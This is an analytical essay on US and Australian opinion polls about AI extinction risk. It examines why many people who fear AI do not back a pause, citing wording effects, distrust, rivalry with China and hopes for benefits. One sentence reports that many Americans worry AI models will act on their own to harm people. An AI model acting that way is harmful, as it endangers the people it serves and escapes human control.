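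## Why low tolerance does not always become support for a pause or regulation

Within about three weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, at least four polling organisations asked Americans about the dangers of AI. Most people said they were worried, but in one poll fewer than half wanted to pause AI development. None of these polls measured risk tolerance, and someone who finds the danger unacceptable may still think a pause is the wrong way to reduce it.

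### The polls of September 2026

Politico and the London polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore. The remaining 15% were presumably unsure.

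In the same poll, 48% said AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The pause option combines two opinions. Someone who fears the next generation of AI but wishes today's were better at diagnosing cancer might want a pause without agreeing that AI is good enough.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

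The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them said AI in the United States is developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right.

In a poll published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 73% were concerned (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). The poll also offered four options for what AI companies in the United States should do about the pace of development. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated.

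AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, and Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares only polls with random samples, because anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel and the results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question. Public First reports a margin of error of 2.2 points, which matches the formula for a simple random sample. AP-NORC had a slightly larger sample but reports a margin of 2.9 points, probably because it accounts for weighting.

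Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023 that people who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Roser interprets Quinnipiac's 73%, the share who said they were concerned, as the share of Americans who believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. A person could be very concerned about a risk of 1 in 10,000, or could think the risk is moderate and accept it for the sake of new medicines, so neither Quinnipiac's 73% nor Politico's 63% measures how many people refuse the risk.

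### How large is the gap?

Subtracting one headline figure from another gives only the smallest possible gap. Suppose A% of respondents hold a view and B% support a policy. If any result below zero counts as zero, then:

- Hold the view and support the policy: at least A + B − 100, and at most the smaller of A and B
- Hold the view without supporting the policy: at least A − B, and at most the smaller of A and 100 − B

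In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause. Between 15% and 52% therefore saw such a risk without wanting a pause. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 33% (63% × 52%). At least 11% both saw such a risk and wanted a pause.

The size of the gap also depends on which policy the pollster offers.

| View | Policy | Hold the view and support the policy | Hold the view without supporting the policy |
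|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk (63%) | Pause (48%) | 11–48% | 15–52% |
| Concerned about survival (73%) | Stop until safety can be evaluated (30%) | 3–30% | 43–70% |
| Concerned about survival (73%) | Stop or slow down (77%) | 50–73% | 0–23% |
| Concerned about survival (73%) | Independent safety standards (86%) | 59–73% | 0–14% |

The last three rows come from the same Quinnipiac poll. At least 43% of Americans were concerned about human survival but did not choose to stop development. Yet at most 23% were concerned but wanted neither a stop nor a slowdown, and at most 14% were concerned but did not want safety standards.

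Politico's poll did not offer slowing down as an option, whereas 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose it. If Quinnipiac had offered the same choice as Politico, 18 of those 47 percentage points would have had to move to a pause to raise support for it from 30% to 48%. Many people who worry about AI but don't support a pause may therefore want slower development.

The Politico totals don't show that anyone saw a moderate or greater risk and wanted to continue. All of the 31% who favoured continuing could have come from the 37% who did not report such a risk. The same is true within each party's voters. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 40% did not report such a risk and 40% wanted to continue. Among Kamala Harris's voters, the figures were 30% and 28%. It would be surprising if nobody held both views, but Politico would have to publish a cross-tabulation of the two answers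 to show how many did.

### Worry and votes

One possible explanation is that few people worry about AI in their daily lives, though the best evidence for this is more than three years old. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults online and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. When people had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

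Respondents supported a pause on some kinds of AI research by 51% to 25%. Only 28% worried at least a fair amount, so at least 23% supported the pause without worrying much. Extinction can't have been the main reason for most supporters either, because only 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years.

People were more inclined to support the pause if they worried more, expected more harm or thought extinction more likely. Low worry could therefore have reduced support in 2023, although it clearly didn't prevent people from supporting a pause. Opinion has since become more negative. Roser notes that in Pew's surveys, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026.

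Low priority at elections is easier to demonstrate, because one pollster has published how voters' answers about extinction and their most important issues overlap. Jain describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

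About 2% of voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and named AI as a priority. Roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about one in 17 of all voters. These shares are almost the same after rounding, so the belief seems to have had hardly any effect on whether voters made AI a priority.

The poll's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. They could name only two issues, so a voter who can't pay the rent may put prices and housing first while still caring a good deal about AI. Jain suggests the danger will seem theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

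Only 6% of voters rank AI among their top two issues, so few candidates lose votes over it. This low priority helps explain why politicians might ignore public opinion on AI, but not why someone would reject a pause in a poll. Answering yes takes no more effort than answering no, even for respondents who rarely think about AI.

### Rivalry with other countries

Some people may reject a pause because they expect China or another country to continue. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents in the Politico poll split over whether it is acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind other countries to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Many respondents, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping the lead.

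A Fox News poll from December 2025 also mentioned China, but its results were far less evenly split. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach that manages the potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Choosing the careful approach did not have to mean losing the lead, whereas Politico's question presented falling behind as a possible result of slowing down. That may be why so many more people hesitated.

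Competing with China seems to matter less to most Americans than controlling AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

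A person who opposes letting the United States fall behind may still have a low tolerance for risk, if she fears that a less careful country would take the lead. Someone else may accept more danger because he wants the United States to be the most powerful country. Both would give the same answer to Politico's question. A pollster could tell them apart by asking whether they would support slowing down if China verifiably did the same.

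In the Politico poll, Harris and Trump voters differed more on whether to pause than on the level of risk. At least a moderate risk was seen by 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters, while 58% and 44% wanted a pause. So at least 12% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters saw such a risk without favouring a pause. These shares are similar, so partisanship can't be the main cause of the gap. Even among Trump voters, slightly more favoured a pause than favoured continuing.

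### Distrust of government and companies

Americans have little confidence in the people who would have to run a pause. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Fox News survey from January 2026 in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. It also reports that Americans have become more doubtful since 2023 that the federal government can regulate AI properly.

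Distrust could either raise or lower support for a pause or regulation. A voter who thinks Congress is incompetent might expect it to write a pause so badly that only careful companies would obey. But 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a voter who distrusts those leaders has a reason to want government to step in. The word "independent" may help explain why Quinnipiac's question about safety standards drew so much support, because people who distrust both politicians and company leaders could imagine someone else in charge.

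None of these polls compares support for a pause among people who trust the government with support among people who don't. The polls show a lot of distrust, but they don't show that it makes people oppose a pause.

The Australian evidence suggests that distrust of companies can increase demand for regulation. Few SARA respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. The majority apparently expected the government to regulate weakly and wanted it to do more.

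### Hope for benefits

Someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a reason to oppose a pause. In Rethink Priorities' poll, people who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. This is better evidence that expected benefits affect people's views than the 31% who chose to continue in Politico's poll, because Politico included the benefits in the wording of that option. Some people who chose it may have cared more about China or about keeping their jobs at a data centre.

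Hope was more common in 2023, when 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, while 53% expected more harm. The questions differ, and people who expect little from AI in their own lives can still hope it will help scientists. CBS News found optimism about scientific advances, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a similar mix of hope and worry.

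People who hope for AI's benefits and oppose a pause may think the risk of extinction is tiny, so their position doesn't necessarily mean they would tolerate a high risk.

### Doubt that a pause would work

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority of Americans expected someone to develop superhuman AI, even though technical obstacles or governments might prevent it. People who expect this might see a pause as pointless.

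Yet just under two thirds of the same sample supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven. Since a bare majority expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway, at least 15% or so must have expected this and still supported a pause. They may have thought a pause would buy time for safety research, or they may have been saying what they would like to happen.

Researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey who believed AGI is inevitable also tended to want faster development. Something similar may be true of the public, but no published poll appears to have measured whether people who oppose a pause think it would fail. This is a serious omission, because doubt that a pause would work is the reason for opposing one that is most compatible with a very low tolerance for risk.

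### How firm is support for a pause?

Support for a pause can change even when people's concern doesn't. In spring 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking researchers to pause some large-scale AI development for at least six months. YouGov described the letter to 20,810 US adults, of whom 69% supported a six-month pause and 13% opposed it.

Critics suspected the question was leading, because it mentioned the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" but no opposing arguments. From 7 to 11 April, YouGov therefore surveyed another 1,000 adult citizens from its opt-in panel and gave each person one of three wordings at random.

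| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, with no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The open letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, plus critics who said it overstated the risks and threatened AI's benefits | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. Each group had about 333 people, so two results could differ by seven points through chance alone, and the test might have missed a modest effect. A very large effect is unlikely, because support for a pause did not collapse among people who read one sentence about its possible downsides.

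Support varied more between the two polls than between the three wordings. With the original wording, it fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second, while concern about extinction stayed at 46%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop in support. The first poll came out soon after the letter, and respondents to the second were asked about possible causes of extinction before they were asked about the pause. Either difference may have affected support, or publicity for the letter may have faded.

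All three wordings also described a mild policy, a six-month pause on "some kinds" of development, and respondents could decide which kinds. Two wordings mentioned that the letter called for a worldwide pause, but none specified who would enforce one. The test shows that a majority liked the idea, but not how many would have supported a long halt that other countries ignored.

Rethink Priorities asked a similar question later that month but tried to make it more neutral. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving the number, and that others disagreed. In this poll, 51% supported a pause and 20% took a neutral position. Roser observes that many people choose a middle answer in polls about AI when they can. Some of the people who supported a pause in YouGov's poll may therefore have held no strong view.

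Poll results vary just as widely in 2026. Politico found 48% in favour of a pause. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, over two thirds agreed with a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to the news site Common Dreams, the proposal would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence. Support was higher for this proposal even though it is much stricter than a six-month pause.

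One possible reason is that the proposal explains what the pause is for and what would end it. Politico paired the pause with the claim that AI is already good enough, and made respondents choose between pausing and an option that promised significant benefits. One poll also sampled likely voters, and the other sampled adults in general. But a gap of about 20 points between two polls in the same month is a reason not to treat either number as the true level of support.

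### Where there is little gap

Support for standards and testing is much higher and more consistent. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% were opposed. The wording matters because respondents had to accept slower development to agree. Even more (91%) thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, but that question included no tradeoff and left the guardrails undefined.

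The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey in which US voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative they were offered. Having no regulation lost every comparison it was in. Voters also said by wide margins, regardless of party or age, that companies should build the most powerful AI systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control.

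Support for regulation is not new, but it too can vary from poll to poll. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 19 points more than wanted a pause. Three months earlier, a Monmouth University poll asked Americans a very similar question and found 55% in favour and 41% against.

Support is lower when people have to choose between strict rules and innovation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans want strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% favour minimal regulation to promote innovation. Noetel reports that 72% of respondents to SARA, the Australian survey, said the government should put managing AI's risks ahead of driving innovation. The difference may partly reflect the word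 "strict", since a person can put safety first and still dislike strict rules. Neither question offered a balanced option, and offering one almost halved support for strict rules in Minderoo's poll.

Other answers in SARA also suggest support for regulation. 83% of respondents said that regulation already lags behind the technology, and nine in ten said that they would trust AI more if there were safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Saying that safeguards would increase trust is not quite the same as supporting a law, but presumably few people who oppose audits would say that audits would reassure them. Lyons-Jones reports that 64% of Australians in the Lowy Institute's 2026 poll said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points since 2024.

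As well as standards, the Australians supported a ten-year delay, with 80% in favor. By the formula above, at least 52% of respondents both put managing risk first and supported the delay. Australians may be more cautious than Americans, and they have no leading AI companies to lose. But the delay question also specified that waiting would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, whereas Politico's and YouGov's questions gave no figure for how much safer a pause would be. SARA therefore asked even people who doubt that a pause would work to assume that it would.

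A pollster could test this explanation by asking three groups of Americans whether they support a pause. The first group would read that the pause cuts the risk tenfold, the second would read that it halves the risk, and the third would read nothing about its effect. If support were 80% in the first group and 48% in the third, uncertainty about what a pause achieves would explain most of the apparent gap between fear of AI and support for a pause.

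### Contradiction or preference?

Someone with a low tolerance for risk can consistently want safety standards but not a pause. Suppose Anna would accept at most a 0.1% risk of catastrophe but expects a 5% risk if nothing changes. She thinks an American pause would reduce the risk only to 4%, because other countries would carry on, while safety standards that other countries might copy would reduce it to 2%. She should choose the standards, even though 2% is still 20 times her limit. If she came to believe that every country would join a pause, she could support one without changing her tolerance.

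Many Americans seem to want AI development regulated but not stopped. Since 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent standards and 30% wanted to stop development, at least 56% supported the standards without choosing to stop. CBS News also found a preference for slowing development over stopping it. People who answer this way may want AI's benefits and think that companies can make it safe if someone forces them to. They can prefer safer development to none and still worry about human survival.

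Other answers look less coherent. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause, so more than a third must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but some probably agreed with anything that sounded cautious. That would also help explain why support for a pause varies so much between polls.

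The coherent reading is hardest to defend when an AI system fails the standards. Requiring companies to pass a safety test means stopping them if they can't. If the test were as strict as the aviation standard that 94% of SARA's respondents endorsed, no company could pass it now, because nobody has a reliable way to show that a risk of extinction is that small. Enforcing the standard literally would halt the development of advanced AI until a company could pass.

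Some people who support standards would accept that outcome. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose stopping only until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, which is close to what such a law would do. Others may support standards because they assume that companies will meet them after a few months of extra work. If those people demanded that the government relax the test as soon as it stopped a popular product, their tolerance for risk would be higher than their answers suggested. Pollsters could find out how many there are by asking everyone who supports mandatory standards, "If no company could meet these standards for the next ten years, should the government still enforce them?"
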